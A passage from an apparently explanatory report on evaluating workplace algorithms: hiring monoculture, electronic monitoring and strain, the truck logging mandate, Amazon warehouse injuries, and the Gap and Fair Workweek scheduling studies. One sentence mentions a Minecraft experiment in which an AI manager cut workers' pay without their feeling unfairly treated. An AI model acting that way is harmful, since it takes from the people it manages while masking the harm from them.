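Their reply is less convincing over several years. Suppose 100 people compete for 90 one-year jobs every year for ten years. Ten people are unemployed each year, so the total is 100 person-years of unemployment whatever the employers do. If the same ten people always lose, each is out of work for a decade, whereas if the losses rotate evenly, everyone is out of work for one year. The first result is surely worse, especially since long unemployment damages health and makes the next interview less likely.

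Hedden and Raghavan accept that this could happen but doubt that using different algorithms would prevent it. A decent algorithm changes its rankings as people gain experience, and separate algorithms can keep excluding the same person. Suppose two employers each hire one person a year. If one ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, neither hires B. If both rankings reverse the next year, B is rejected again.

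That example shows that variety doesn't guarantee turnover, but it doesn't show which system produces more turnover. When a vendor reuses game results for 330 days, its information about an applicant can't improve in that time, whatever she learns. The fixed number of jobs refutes the claim that a monoculture puts more people out of work. The better argument, which a fixed number of jobs doesn't refute, is that one vendor's mistakes shouldn't fall on the same people every time. To test this argument, an evaluator would have to follow applicants for years and compare how long they stay unemployed under shared and separate screens.

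A monoculture also has some advantages for applicants. It may be easier to find and fix bias in one algorithm than in ninety. In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, each applicant could take only one job. When all employers shared a model, the same few people received most of the offers and could choose among them, so applicants who got a job were more likely to get an employer they preferred. Sending many applications also helped less, which is fairer to people who have little time to apply. Someone who sent 30 was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

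### When a more accurate tool makes hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a monoculture can lower the quality of hiring even when the shared algorithm is better than the recruiters it replaces.

In an invented example, two banks each hire one of three candidates, and chance decides which bank goes first. Ana is worth 200 points to either bank, Ben 100 and Carl nothing. Each bank's own recruiter ranks them correctly 80% of the time, puts Ana last 10% of the time and puts Ben last the other 10%. The software makes half as many mistakes, putting Ana last 5% of the time and Ben last another 5%. The two recruiters make their mistakes independently, while the software gives both banks the same ranking.

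| Average value of a bank's hire | Other bank uses its recruiter | Other bank uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Bank uses its own recruiter | 144.5 | 142.25 |
| Bank uses the software | 149.75 | 142.5 |

Each bank does better with the software, whatever the other bank does. Yet when both use it, they average 142.5 points, compared with 144.5 when both use their recruiters. The average is lower because Ana goes unhired more often. With the software, both banks miss her whenever it overlooks her, which happens 5% of the time. With two recruiters, she goes unhired only if both overlook her, which happens 1% of the time. Ben goes unhired more often with the recruiters, but he is worth fewer points.

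Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two conditions, such a case exists no matter how accurate the recruiters are. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second choice. The second is that an employer hiring second does better if the first employer used a less accurate ranking. This can happen without any sudden software failure, and neither bank would notice anything wrong, because each did choose the better tool.

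The losses in their examples are small. In one with three candidates, the total value of the hires was about 4% lower with the shared algorithm, and in one with three employers, the average fell from 0.552 to 0.551. If the software is much more accurate than the recruiters, everyone gains from it. Under some assumptions about ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference or even helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can get in a related model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan report that employers who can choose freely between shared and separate rankings always achieve at least half of the best possible total, and usually much more.

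These totals measure the value of hires to employers. In the example, two people get jobs either way, so the total is a poor measure of how applicants fare as a group, though the difference between the two cases matters to Ana.

A shared algorithm could also avoid the loss by combining many independent opinions into one score. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, employers chose better candidates when they all used the average of their estimates than when each used its own. But every recruiter would first have to assess every candidate, and employers buy screening software to avoid that work.

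## Measuring what monitoring at work does to workers

A hiring tool affects an applicant for a few weeks, but someone who gets the job may work under monitoring software every day. Electronic monitoring means using devices or software to collect, store, analyse and report data on what workers do. Examples include a warehouse scanner that logs each packer's pace and a program that records which websites an office worker opens.

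Monitoring only records what a worker does, while automated task allocation determines what she does next and automated scheduling determines when she works. One product can do all three, since software that gives a packer her next order also has a record of how quickly she finished the last one. Measuring the three functions separately still makes sense, because a packer might benefit from one and be harmed by another.

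### Job strain

Job strain occurs when the demands of a job exceed the resources a worker has to meet them. Demands include a fast pace, tight deadlines and angry customers. Resources include autonomy, support and the chance to use one's skills. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) draws on Robert Karasek's 1979 theory of how strain arises. In this theory, demands heighten a worker's arousal. If she doesn't have enough freedom to act on it, for instance by changing the order of her tasks, it turns into strain, which harms her in the long term. Monitoring could therefore cause strain by adding demands, such as a faster target, or by removing resources, such as the freedom to pause.

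Surveys measure demands by asking, for example, how often people work at high speed or to tight deadlines. Answers about the speed and volume of work measure its intensity. Other questions cover resources, such as whether a worker can take a break when she wants one. Researchers need separate questions for exhaustion, such as how often she feels drained after work. If they included exhaustion in the strain score, they would be bound to find that strained workers are exhausted.

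Suppose a packer scores 60 out of 100 for demands and 50 for resources. If a new monitoring system brings a faster target, her demands might rise to 70. If it penalises pauses instead, her resources might fall to 40. The gap grows from 10 points to 20 in both cases, but the employer would have to fix the target in the first and the penalty in the second, so a study should report both scores as well as the gap. Researchers who use the gap are also choosing to treat a point of demands as equal to a point of resources, which the survey can't confirm.

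### Two meta-analyses

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, summarise what researchers knew about monitoring by the early 2020s. The later journal version of *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covered 94 samples with 23,461 workers, and found more stress among monitored workers but no evidence that they performed better. Siegel and colleagues combined 70 samples from 63 studies and reached similar conclusions. The two teams searched the same literature, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate sets of data would provide.

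| Outcome in Siegel and colleagues' analysis | Samples | Correlation with monitoring (r) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting the employer's resources | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one thing that goes with the other. The correlation between monitoring and stress is 0.11, which squared is about 0.012, so monitoring accounts for roughly 1% of the differences in stress between workers. If an employer monitored half of its staff and stress followed a bell curve, about 54% of the monitored workers would have above-average stress, compared with 46% of the others. That difference is small for one worker but could add up to a lot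 of stress across a large workforce.

The correlation between monitoring and stress also varies widely around its average. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.18 across studies. If they follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −0.24 and 0.46, which means that monitoring is associated with less stress in some workplaces and much more in others.

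How employers use the data may explain part of this variation. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 where the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 where it didn't. A correlation of 0.27 means about 61% of monitored workers would have above-average stress, compared with 39% of unmonitored workers. The correlation between monitoring and satisfaction was −0.25 where workers had performance targets and −0.08 where they didn't, though the confidence intervals overlap. These comparisons are between different studies, so workplaces with feedback or targets may also have been stricter in other ways.

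Ravid and colleagues found that workers had more positive attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive, and that monitoring with no explicit purpose brought no gain in performance. Siegel and colleagues expected monitoring to do less harm when it served workers' own development, but too few studies had examined this for them to tell. Workers probably react better when an employer explains what it records and why. There is much less evidence that stating a kind purpose makes up for a harsh target.

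The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.00 in laboratory studies and 0.16 in field studies. Laboratory studies may understate the harm because participants' jobs aren't at risk. In one experiment, for example, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. But nearly all the field studies lacked random assignment, so they may overstate the harm if employers monitor stressful jobs more. We can't tell from these data which explanation is right.

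Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and most of the field research was done in call centres, so the results cover older technology and a narrow range of jobs.

### Two large European surveys

Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) compares the three functions using the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey. The survey asks whether a computer program monitors people's performance, allocates their tasks or determines when they work. Eurofound's *A new world of work*, which reports earlier results from the survey, counts people who say that a program does so "to a large or some extent".

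| Function | EU employees who report it | Association with job strain | Among people in strained jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance monitoring | 19% | Among the strongest | More exhaustion and work–family conflict, less engagement |
| Task allocation | 18% | Weakest | No clear difference |
| Scheduling | 10% | Among the strongest | Slightly better outcomes, at the margin of statistical significance |

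The last column shows whether there is an interaction, meaning that two factors together go with a worse outcome than the sum of their separate associations would predict. Suppose exhaustion is 10 points higher in strained jobs and 3 points higher under monitoring. Without an interaction, monitored workers in strained jobs would score 13 points higher than unmonitored workers in unstrained jobs. Eurofound found that performance monitoring and strain together went with slightly more exhaustion than such a sum would predict. If monitoring causes the extra exhaustion, a productivity monitor would add the most exhaustion for packers with the hardest jobs.

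The other large survey is AIM-WORK, for which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed more than 70,000 people by phoning a random sample of mobile numbers in all 27 member states. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports that employers digitally monitored the working hours of 37% of workers and the entry and exit of 36%. Software automatically allocated the working time of 24%, more than twice Eurofound's 10%. The two surveys ask different questions, and people may say that software allocates their hours without feeling that it determines when they work. An estimate of how many people a system affects therefore means little without the wording of the question.

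AIM-WORK also shows that the effects depend on which tools are combined. About 7% of workers, mostly in sectors such as mining, transport and logistics, had their location tracked and their work directed by software. They reported more stress and less autonomy. Another 9%, most often in finance and insurance, had their computer activity monitored and their performance evaluated by software, but their working conditions were not significantly worse. The 2% who experienced every form of monitoring and algorithmic management were also worse off.

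Two papers from 2026 analyse the same data further. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that software that directs how people carry out tasks, or sets their pace, had the strongest associations with low autonomy and intense work. Workers subject to several practices tended to have worse outcomes than those subject to one. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026) found the negative associations almost exclusively in central and eastern member states, while western countries generally showed neutral results. It attributes this difference to labour market institutions. That is plausible, because a works council can negotiate over how managers use a log, but these countries also differ in many other ways.

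### Whether monitoring causes the strain

These surveys show associations at one point in time, which may be confounded. Monitoring may cause strain, but employers may also install monitors where workers are already under strain, for instance because a busy warehouse keeps missing its deadlines. Routine work is easier to monitor, and it gives people less autonomy with or without a monitor. Findings on counterproductive behaviour have the same problem, since an employer that suspects theft has a reason to buy cameras.

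An employer that plans to install a monitor at all its sites can settle the direction of cause and effect at little extra cost by randomising the order in which sites get it. Suppose a company with 40 warehouses draws lots to choose 20 that get the monitor in January, and the rest get it in July. Packers answer the same questions about exhaustion in December and June. If average exhaustion rises from 40 to 48 points in the first group and from 40 to 43 in the second, the estimated effect is 8 − 3 = 5 points. The other three points come from something that affected both groups, such as a busy spring.

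The evaluator also has to follow people who leave. If the most exhausted packers resign before June, measuring only those who remain will understate the harm from monitoring. To find out which feature causes the harm, the company could then switch off the pace target in a random half of the warehouses and keep the log running.

### What electronic logs did to truck drivers

Crash and injury records don't rely on workers' own reports. Some of the best evidence of this kind comes from a natural experiment, in which a rule change affects one group much more than another. On 18 December 2017, the United States began requiring nearly all heavy trucks to carry electronic logging devices. These simple monitors, which don't need AI, record drivers' working hours and are harder to falsify than paper logbooks.

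The rule was meant to protect drivers and other road users from fatigue. In 2015 the government estimated that it would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas's *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested this with data on four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the rule changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these companies as a comparison group for the small firms that had waited until they had to comply.

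MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports earlier results on the electronic logging device (ELD) rule for truck drivers. Before the rule, 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators found an intentional violation of the limits on working hours. The share fell to 8.0% once the rule took effect and to 6.0% after strict enforcement began in April 2018, but the other outcomes were less encouraging.

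| Change in weekly average, 2017 to 2018 | Independent owner-operators | Firms with 2–6 trucks | Large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe driving violations | +43.4% | +18.6% | +6.5% |
| Crashes | +11.6% | Roughly the same rise | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

By the same calculation as for the 40 warehouses, unsafe driving violations rose about 37 percentage points more among owner-operators than among large firms (43.4 − 6.5). The published study reports an increase of 26% for firms with one truck, alongside a 43% fall in violations of the hours limits. Crashes among small firms did not fall, and may have risen.

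The likely reason is that most of these drivers earn more when they deliver more, so a driver who can no longer work illegal hours can protect her income by driving faster. Unsafe driving is also linked much more strongly to fatal truck crashes than fatigue, whose link is fairly limited. An evaluator who measured only what the device records would have judged the rule a great success.

The method assumes that, without the rule, small and large firms would have changed by similar amounts. A boom in freight that put more small trucks on the road could break that assumption, so the researchers adjusted for freight volumes, the number of registered firms and the number of inspections. The data end less than nine months after the rule began, and drivers may have adapted since.

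One critic disputes the finding on unsafe driving. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, an analyst named Bryan finds that speeding violations across the industry fell sharply from the eight months before April 2018 to the eight months after. He suggests that drivers slow down when their employers can see their speed, which could well be true of fleets that monitor it. But more than three of his "before" months fall after the rule took effect, and his industry-wide figures have no comparison group and don't show what happened to the small firms. He doesn't dispute the findings on crashes. Elking (2022) also compared groups before and after the rule and found that it did not reduce road deaths.

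### Pace and injuries in warehouses

Automation can prevent some injuries and cause others. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its traditional ones. The robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries, such as broken bones that keep people off work, and 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain that lead to lighter duties.

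Suppose a traditional warehouse has 100 severe and 100 non-severe injuries a year. The robotic equivalent would have 60 severe and 177 non-severe injuries. A manager who counted only injuries that cost working days would report a 40% improvement, even though total injuries rose 19%, from 200 to 237. On these invented starting figures, the change is good for workers overall if a severe injury is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a non-severe one (77/40). That seems likely for a broken leg and a mild sprain, but less obvious if the "non-severe" injury is a wrist that never fully recovers.

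The researchers attribute the extra non-severe injuries at least partly to a faster pace. Posts by Amazon workers support this, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). Those who worked with robots called the job less exhausting, but some had to pick items two to three times as fast as workers in traditional warehouses. The study measures the effects of robots and the pace that comes with them, so it can't show how many of these injuries would disappear if Amazon stopped logging each worker's speed.

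Amazon's injury rate was 40% lower in 2020 than in 2019, and the company's analysts tried to find out why in an internal study called Project Soteria. They used data on about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks and examined 42 possible factors, including customer demand, the weight people lifted and written warnings. The US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions later obtained some of the study's documents.

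Amazon had stopped monitoring work rates in early March 2020 and paused automatic warnings for slow work two weeks later. The analysts concluded that pausing the warnings had helped reduce injuries. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed. They also estimated that 15 extra hours of flexible time off cut an average full-time worker's chance of reporting an injury by 15%. They recommended keeping the pause, but company leaders refused because they feared an effect on productivity, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*.

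This evidence is useful because the analysts worked for the employer and had better data than any outsider. But the pause coincided with a pandemic and a period of unlimited unpaid leave, and even an analysis of 42 factors may not separate their effects. The doubled risk after a warning could also be partly due to injuries leading to warnings. For example, a packer with a sore back might slow down, get a warning for it, and report the injury a week later. The committee didn't receive all the documents, and it started from a critical view of the company.

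Amazon rejects the committee's conclusions. It argues that if speed caused injuries, they would have risen with its productivity, and it says they didn't. That argument is weak, because new equipment or training could have prevented more injuries than speed caused. But the case against Amazon isn't settled either, since the body that heard the appeal overturned Washington State's 2021 and 2022 citations for unsafe warehouse work. Randomizing the rollout of the pause in warnings would have been a much better test of whether speed causes injuries, and Amazon could have arranged this more easily than almost any other employer.

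### Benefits to workers, and whether output is one

Some monitoring protects the people it records. A location device can help rescuers find a worker after an accident, and an employer can choose to use it only for that. An electronic log lets a truck driver prove to a dispatcher that she has no legal driving hours left. A log can also protect a packer from a team leader who dislikes her and calls her lazy, if she can see the log and correct its mistakes.

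Workers may also trust software more than a supervisor. In a 15-day field experiment at a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, Bing Bai and colleagues randomly assigned workers to get their lists of items to pick from either a machine that supposedly ran an algorithm or a person. Both used the same rule to divide the work. Workers who thought an algorithm assigned their work considered the process fairer and picked about 16–18% more efficiently.

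This tests task allocation, not monitoring, but is good evidence that people can welcome an automated manager. It doesn't show that the algorithm treated them better, since the rule was identical. Whether people feel fairly treated is a separate outcome from whether they are, as in the Minecraft experiment, where an AI manager cut people's pay without making them feel unfairly treated.

Whether a worker benefits from higher output depends on how she is paid and how the faster work affects her. Suppose a packer handles 100 items an hour and then speeds up to 117. At 15 cents an item, her pay rises from $15.00 to $17.55 an hour. On a fixed hourly wage of $15, she gains nothing unless the extra output earns her a bonus or makes her job more secure. If her employer then makes 117 the new target, she has to keep up the faster pace for the same money. If the employer disciplines the slowest 5%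 of packers, some packers will be disciplined however fast everybody works.

The extra items might also take her no more effort, for example because she spends less time arguing about who got the easy list. An evaluator can check this by recording pay per hour, exhaustion and injuries alongside output. In the studies that Siegel and colleagues combined, monitoring on average did not improve performance and slightly increased stress, so there was often no extra output to share. For the truck drivers, higher measured output could be a sign of danger, because a driver who speeds to protect her pay may look more productive for every hour on her log.

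## Measuring what work schedules do to workers

A work schedule also determines when someone can sleep, study or look after her children. Surveys link automated scheduling to job strain, but they can't show what would happen if an employer changed the schedules. Better evidence comes from an experiment at the clothing retailer Gap and from American laws that regulate scheduling.

### From a sales forecast to a shift

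Williams, Lambert and colleagues, in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, describe how large retailers usually draw up a rota.

1. The finance department looks up a store's sales or customer numbers for the same week last year, and an algorithm adjusts them for business trends and the weather.
2. Another algorithm converts the forecast into hours of labour.
3. The software gives hours to full-time staff, then spreads the rest among part-time staff according to when they are available.
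4. The store manager edits the draft and publishes it.

Suppose a supermarket expects 1,200 customers on Saturday and schedules one hour of work for every 20 customers, or 60 hours in total. If a new forecast on Thursday lowers the number to 1,080, the store needs only 54 hours, and a cashier loses a six-hour shift. The chain saves the wages for that shift, but the cashier goes without them and may still owe a babysitter.

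Four settings largely determine how much of this uncertainty falls on workers.

| Setting | What it controls | What a loose setting can cost a worker |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | How far ahead the rota becomes final | Time to arrange childcare, classes or a second job |
| Minimum rest | The shortest gap between two shifts | Sleep |
| Stability | How much shifts can differ from week to week | A regular routine and a predictable income |
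| On-call use | Whether the employer can cancel a tentative shift a few hours before it starts | Free time that she keeps open without pay |

Building a rule into the software can work better than asking managers to follow it. Gap ended on-call shifts immediately by changing its software so that managers couldn't enter them. It also told managers to publish schedules two weeks ahead, but three stores in the study rarely did.

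Customers cause only part of the uncertainty. At Gap, changes in customer numbers explained just 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Managers blamed late changes to deliveries and promotions, as well as visits by executives. One manager had to add 100 to 150 hours of work after getting four days' notice of a visit, which better forecasts of customer numbers would not have prevented.

### Measures of schedule instability

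Schedule instability means that the number or timing of a worker's hours varies, or changes at short notice, without the worker choosing it. A cashier swapping a shift to go to a concert does not count.

Surveys usually ask about short notice, late changes, cancelled shifts, on-call shifts and "clopenings". A clopening is a closing shift followed by the next opening shift. Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez (2026), in *Fair Workweek laws in the US*, count these shifts as a clopening only if the worker has less than 11 hours off between them.

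Researchers with access to an employer's records can measure how much a worker's weekly hours vary by dividing the standard deviation of those hours by their average. They can also calculate the chance that two of her shifts, picked at random, start at the same hour. Williams and colleagues published the schedules of two Gap employees that show why it helps to do both.

| | Hours in each of four weeks | Variation in hours | Chance of the same start time |
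|---|---|---|---|
| Associate A | 5, 10, 11, 12 | 0.28 | 100% |
| Associate B | 17.5, 22.25, 13, 19.25 | 0.19 | 19% |

Associate A always starts at 6 a.m. but has a less predictable income than Associate B. Associate B works a steadier number of hours, but the shifts start anywhere between 5 a.m. and 3:30 p.m.

Workers' survey answers can differ from their schedule records. About 70% of the Gap employees surveyed said they generally worked the same days each week, but the chance that two weeks of an employee's schedule had exactly the same days was about 23%. The employees may have meant that their days were roughly the same, so a study should use both surveys and records.

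### The Gap experiment

Between November 2015 and August 2016, 28 Gap stores around San Francisco and Chicago took part in an experiment on more stable schedules. Nineteen stores received the intervention and nine served as controls. The researchers assigned only 25 of the stores at random, because the other three had helped develop the intervention and stayed in the group that received it.

The intervention had five components:

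- an app that let employees swap shifts without involving a manager
- standard start and end times for shifts across the store
- a core schedule that gave each employee more consistent days and times
- a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week for some part-time staff
- extra staff at times when the researchers' analysis showed that a store had too few

Gap had already introduced two weeks' notice of schedules and banned on-call shifts in all its American stores. Both groups had these protections, so the experiment can't measure their effects.

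Managers promised to carry out the components as far as business allowed, but did so unevenly. Thirteen of the 19 stores received extra staff, and the other six did not because the analysis found no need. Two stores never used the 20-hour guarantee, and the rest gave it to 77 people in total. Of the part-time employees who had the app, 62% used it to offer or pick up a shift. Managers in both groups published 90% of schedules on time, excluding the three stores that rarely gave two weeks' notice.

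Schedules became only slightly more stable. The start or end time moved by at least 15 minutes for 41% of shifts during the intervention, compared with 46% without it. Some of the instability may have moved to managers. One manager said they came in at 2 a.m. because they couldn't ask the staff to do it.

The financial results were better than these small changes might suggest. Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Doing Well by Doing Good* that productivity, measured as sales per hour of labour, rose by 5.1%. Sales rose by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%.

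It is less clear whether employees shared in the gain. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* attributes the saving in labour to greater effort and fewer late arrivals, not to cuts in scheduled hours. But Williams and colleagues found that employees were scheduled for an average of 16.6 hours a week during the intervention and 17.7 hours without it. Those averages partly cover different times of year, so they don't prove that the intervention cut anyone's hours, but they are a reason to check pay, especially since about half of part-time staff wanted more hours.

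In the first report, Williams and colleagues estimated that median sales rose 7% while the intervention was running. The median describes a typical result and isn't skewed by a few extreme ones. The later figure of 3.3% comes from an intent-to-treat analysis, which compares every store in the intervention group with every control store, whether or not managers did what they had promised. If half the stores in a group ignored an intervention and the other half gained 6%, the intent-to-treat estimate would be 3%. It isn't clear how much of the gap between the two figures each difference explains.

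The researchers' estimate of the productivity gain rose from 5.1% to 16.4% when they accounted for how fully stores had adopted the intervention. The lower figure is the better guide for a retailer deciding whether to ask its managers to adopt the intervention, because they will probably also comply only partly.

The evidence on health comes from Williams, Lambert and colleagues' *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report*, which uses surveys of 697 employees, 48% of those eligible. Self-rated sleep quality improved by 6–8%, or about 0.2 points on a four-point scale, and this result held up in every version of the analysis. The standard error is 0.08, so the true improvement could plausibly be between about 0.04 and 0.36 points.

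The other results were mixed. Financial difficulties fell significantly only when the researchers adjusted for household income and other characteristics, and the evidence of lower stress was weaker still. Severe food insecurity and conflict between work and family did not change significantly. When researchers test seven outcomes in several ways, one or two results may look significant by chance, so the improvement in sleep is the only reliable one, although workers reported it themselves and knew their store was trying to improve their schedules.

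### Difference-in-differences and the Seattle law

In 2017 Seattle began requiring large retail and food-service employers to give hourly workers two weeks' notice of their schedules and to pay extra for late changes and for shifts less than ten hours apart. *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty* (Harknett, Schneider and Irwin, 2021) evaluated the law with 1,942 surveys from Seattle and 15,747 from 24 other metropolitan areas. The comparison workers in those other areas were all employed by companies that the law covered in Seattle.

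The method is difference-in-differences, as it was for the truck drivers. It subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group. The following figures show the share of workers whose schedules had been changed late without extra pay.

| | 2017, before the law | 2019 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 70% | 51% | −19 |
| Other cities | 68% | 62% | −6 |
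| Difference | | | −13 |

The practice also became less common in cities without such a law, so the estimated effect is 13 points, not 19.

As with the trucking firms, this works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, an assumption known as *parallel trends*. If a shortage of workers in Seattle would have cut unpaid changes by ten points anyway, the law's real effect was nine points. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but nobody had collected the data to do so here. Harknett and colleagues found that instability stayed level from 2017 to 2019 in places without scheduling laws, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't show the trend in Seattle itself.

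| Outcome in Seattle | Estimated effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| At least two weeks' notice | +11 |
| On-call shifts | −7, not quite significant |
| Clopenings | −6, not quite significant |
| Good or very good sleep | +11 |
| At least one material hardship, such as going hungry or struggling to pay bills | −10 |
| Very or pretty happy | +7 |
| Psychological distress | No significant effect |

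More than 40% of covered workers still had less than two weeks' notice two years after the law took effect.

Harknett and colleagues also used the law to predict what would happen if instability disappeared altogether. Their model suggests that the share of workers who sleep well would rise from 31% to 80%. I would not

 rely on that figure. The law removed only half of one type of instability out of the six the researchers counted, and the prediction is for removing three, which is far beyond anything they observed.

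A more basic weakness of the comparison is that only one of the cities, Seattle, had the law, so nobody can separate the law's effect from anything else that happened there at the time. More surveys from Seattle wouldn't solve this, but data from more cities with similar laws would help. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*, a June 2026 review with the same title as the study, rates the study's causal evidence as low.

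### Five laws compared

Schneider and colleagues supplied such data by surveying 87,123 hourly workers at 217 large retail and food-service companies between 2017 and 2023. They studied similar laws in Seattle, Oregon, New York City, Chicago and Philadelphia. For each law, they made a separate difference-in-differences comparison with places that had no such law, then averaged the five results with equal weight.

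| Outcome | Level before the laws | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| At least two weeks' notice | 45% | +13 points |
| Clopening in the past month | 45% | −8 points |
| Change to a shift's timing in the past month | 65% | −7 points |
| Cancelled shift in the past month | 15% | No significant effect |
| On-call shift in the past month | 24% | No significant effect |
| Usual weekly hours | 33.6 | No significant effect |

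The results for notice are the most dependable. The estimated effect on timing changes was smaller or absent under some other methods of analysis. The researchers recruited workers through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and only about 1% of people who saw one completed the survey. This is less of a problem for measuring changes over time than for measuring levels, provided the same kinds of people kept responding.

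Employers might recover the cost of better schedules by cutting pay or benefits, so Schneider and colleagues applied the same method to hourly wages, paid sick leave, paid holidays, and health and dental insurance. None declined, and health insurance coverage may have risen slightly. The survey covered only people with jobs, so it couldn't detect people who lost work or never got hired because of a law. Schneider and colleagues cite a separate study by Pickens and Sojourner that found no effect on employment in New York.

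The laws worked much better in some places than in others. The share of workers with two weeks' notice rose by about 5 percentage points in Philadelphia and 25 in New York, the smallest and largest increases. New York also had the largest fall in clopenings, at 15 points. Schneider and colleagues suggest that stronger enforcement explains New York's results, and point to large settlements with Chipotle and Starbucks. The department that enforces New York's scheduling law has done little to enforce the city's law on hiring audits.

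Enforcement is a plausible explanation, but there is little evidence for it. The study used three years of surveys after each law began, so its New York data end in about 2020, and the city announced the settlements in 2022 and 2025. The penalties can't have caused the earlier improvement, although the investigations behind them might have contributed. New York's results also cover only fast-food workers, and Chicago's law began during the pandemic.

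### Testing the software itself

None of these studies randomly varied the scheduling algorithm. Gap's software kept drafting schedules as before in all 28 stores, and managers in the intervention group usually overrode some or all of each draft. The laws imposed new requirements on employers but let them decide how to meet them. The studies are therefore good evidence that employers can make schedules more stable, and reasonable evidence that this improves sleep. They don't show whether scheduling software is better or worse for workers than a rota drawn up by hand.

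Some research comes closer. Schneider and colleagues describe a 2025 working paper by Kwon and Raman, who used a scheduling vendor's records from three employers. It also tested laws rather than software, and found that they increased notice without reducing hours. *The Effect of Using Participatory Working Time Scheduling Software on Employee Well-Being* studies software that involves employees in planning their shifts. It is a cohort study without random assignment, so its results may be confounded. It measures control over shifts, ability to work, health, distress, short sleep and conflict between work and private life, all of which would suit a test of any scheduler.

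A supermarket chain with 60 stores could run a proper test as follows.

1. The chain draws lots to divide the stores into four groups of 15. One keeps the current settings, one gets a minimum rest of 11 hours, one gets a setting that keeps shifts similar from week to week, and one gets both.
2. Every store keeps the labour budget it would otherwise have had, so that extra staff don't distort the results.
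3. The software saves each draft, the published rota and every later change, with the time, the reason and the person who asked for it.
4. Researchers survey staff and managers before the change and six months after it, and collect records of pay, hours and sick leave.
5. They compare stores according to the settings that the lottery gave them, even where managers overrode those settings.

With this design, the chain can estimate the effect of each setting by comparing 30 stores with 30 others. Gap introduced five changes together, so its experiment can't show which of them improved sleep.

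The log of overrides matters because workers work the published rota, not the draft. Suppose the software drafts 100 clopenings a month for the group under the current settings and none for the group under the minimum-rest setting. If managers remove 60 from the first group's rota and add 10 to the second's, workers get 40 clopenings in the first group and 10 in the second. A vendor that compared only the drafts would report a reduction of 100, when the real reduction was 30. If the log also records who asked for each change, evaluators can distinguish a shift swap that a cashier wanted from a cut that her manager imposed, which they could not do with Gap's measure of changed shifts.

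People in the same store share a manager and a set of customers, so each additional response from a store adds less information than a response from an independent person would. Suppose 30 people in each of the 60 stores respond, 1,800 in total, and 5% of the variation in sleep quality is between stores. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.45, making the survey about as informative as one of 735 independent people. Adding stores would help more than adding respondents in the same stores.

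Researchers also need to follow people who leave, as in a study of monitoring. *Unstable hours, unequal health*, a study of American workers whose hours fluctuate, follows people even when they cut their hours or stop working for health reasons.

If a lottery isn't possible, an evaluator can survey workers at sites that a new law or setting covers and at sites of the same company that it doesn't. Ideally, some of the uncovered sites would be nearby and others far away. Harknett and colleagues found somewhat smaller effects when they compared Seattle workers with workers just outside the city, perhaps because employers had changed schedules there too. Several rounds of surveys before the change would let the evaluator check for parallel trends, which the Seattle study couldn't do.

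To measure the software's own effect, the chain would need another group of stores where managers write the schedule without it. The comparison should include the time managers spend on scheduling. The manager of one large Gap store said that preparing a schedule took three days before the store adopted more stable shifts and four hours afterward.

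## Consulting workers and applicants in an evaluation

Workers in studies of monitoring and scheduling mostly answer questions that researchers have written. They can also help choose the questions, investigate the system themselves, or share in the decision about it. In a consultation, an organisation asks people for their views before it decides, but keeps the decision for itself.

Affected people can have four roles in an evaluation. A warehouse packer, for example, is a source of data when she answers a survey or a system logs her work, and someone else interprets the results. She is a consultant when she advises on what to measure, and a party to the decision when she or her representative can change or block the system. She is an independent investigator when she gathers evidence without needing the operator's permission.

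Suppose a warehouse company reviews its productivity monitor after six months. The following four results are invented, but they could all be true of the same monitor.

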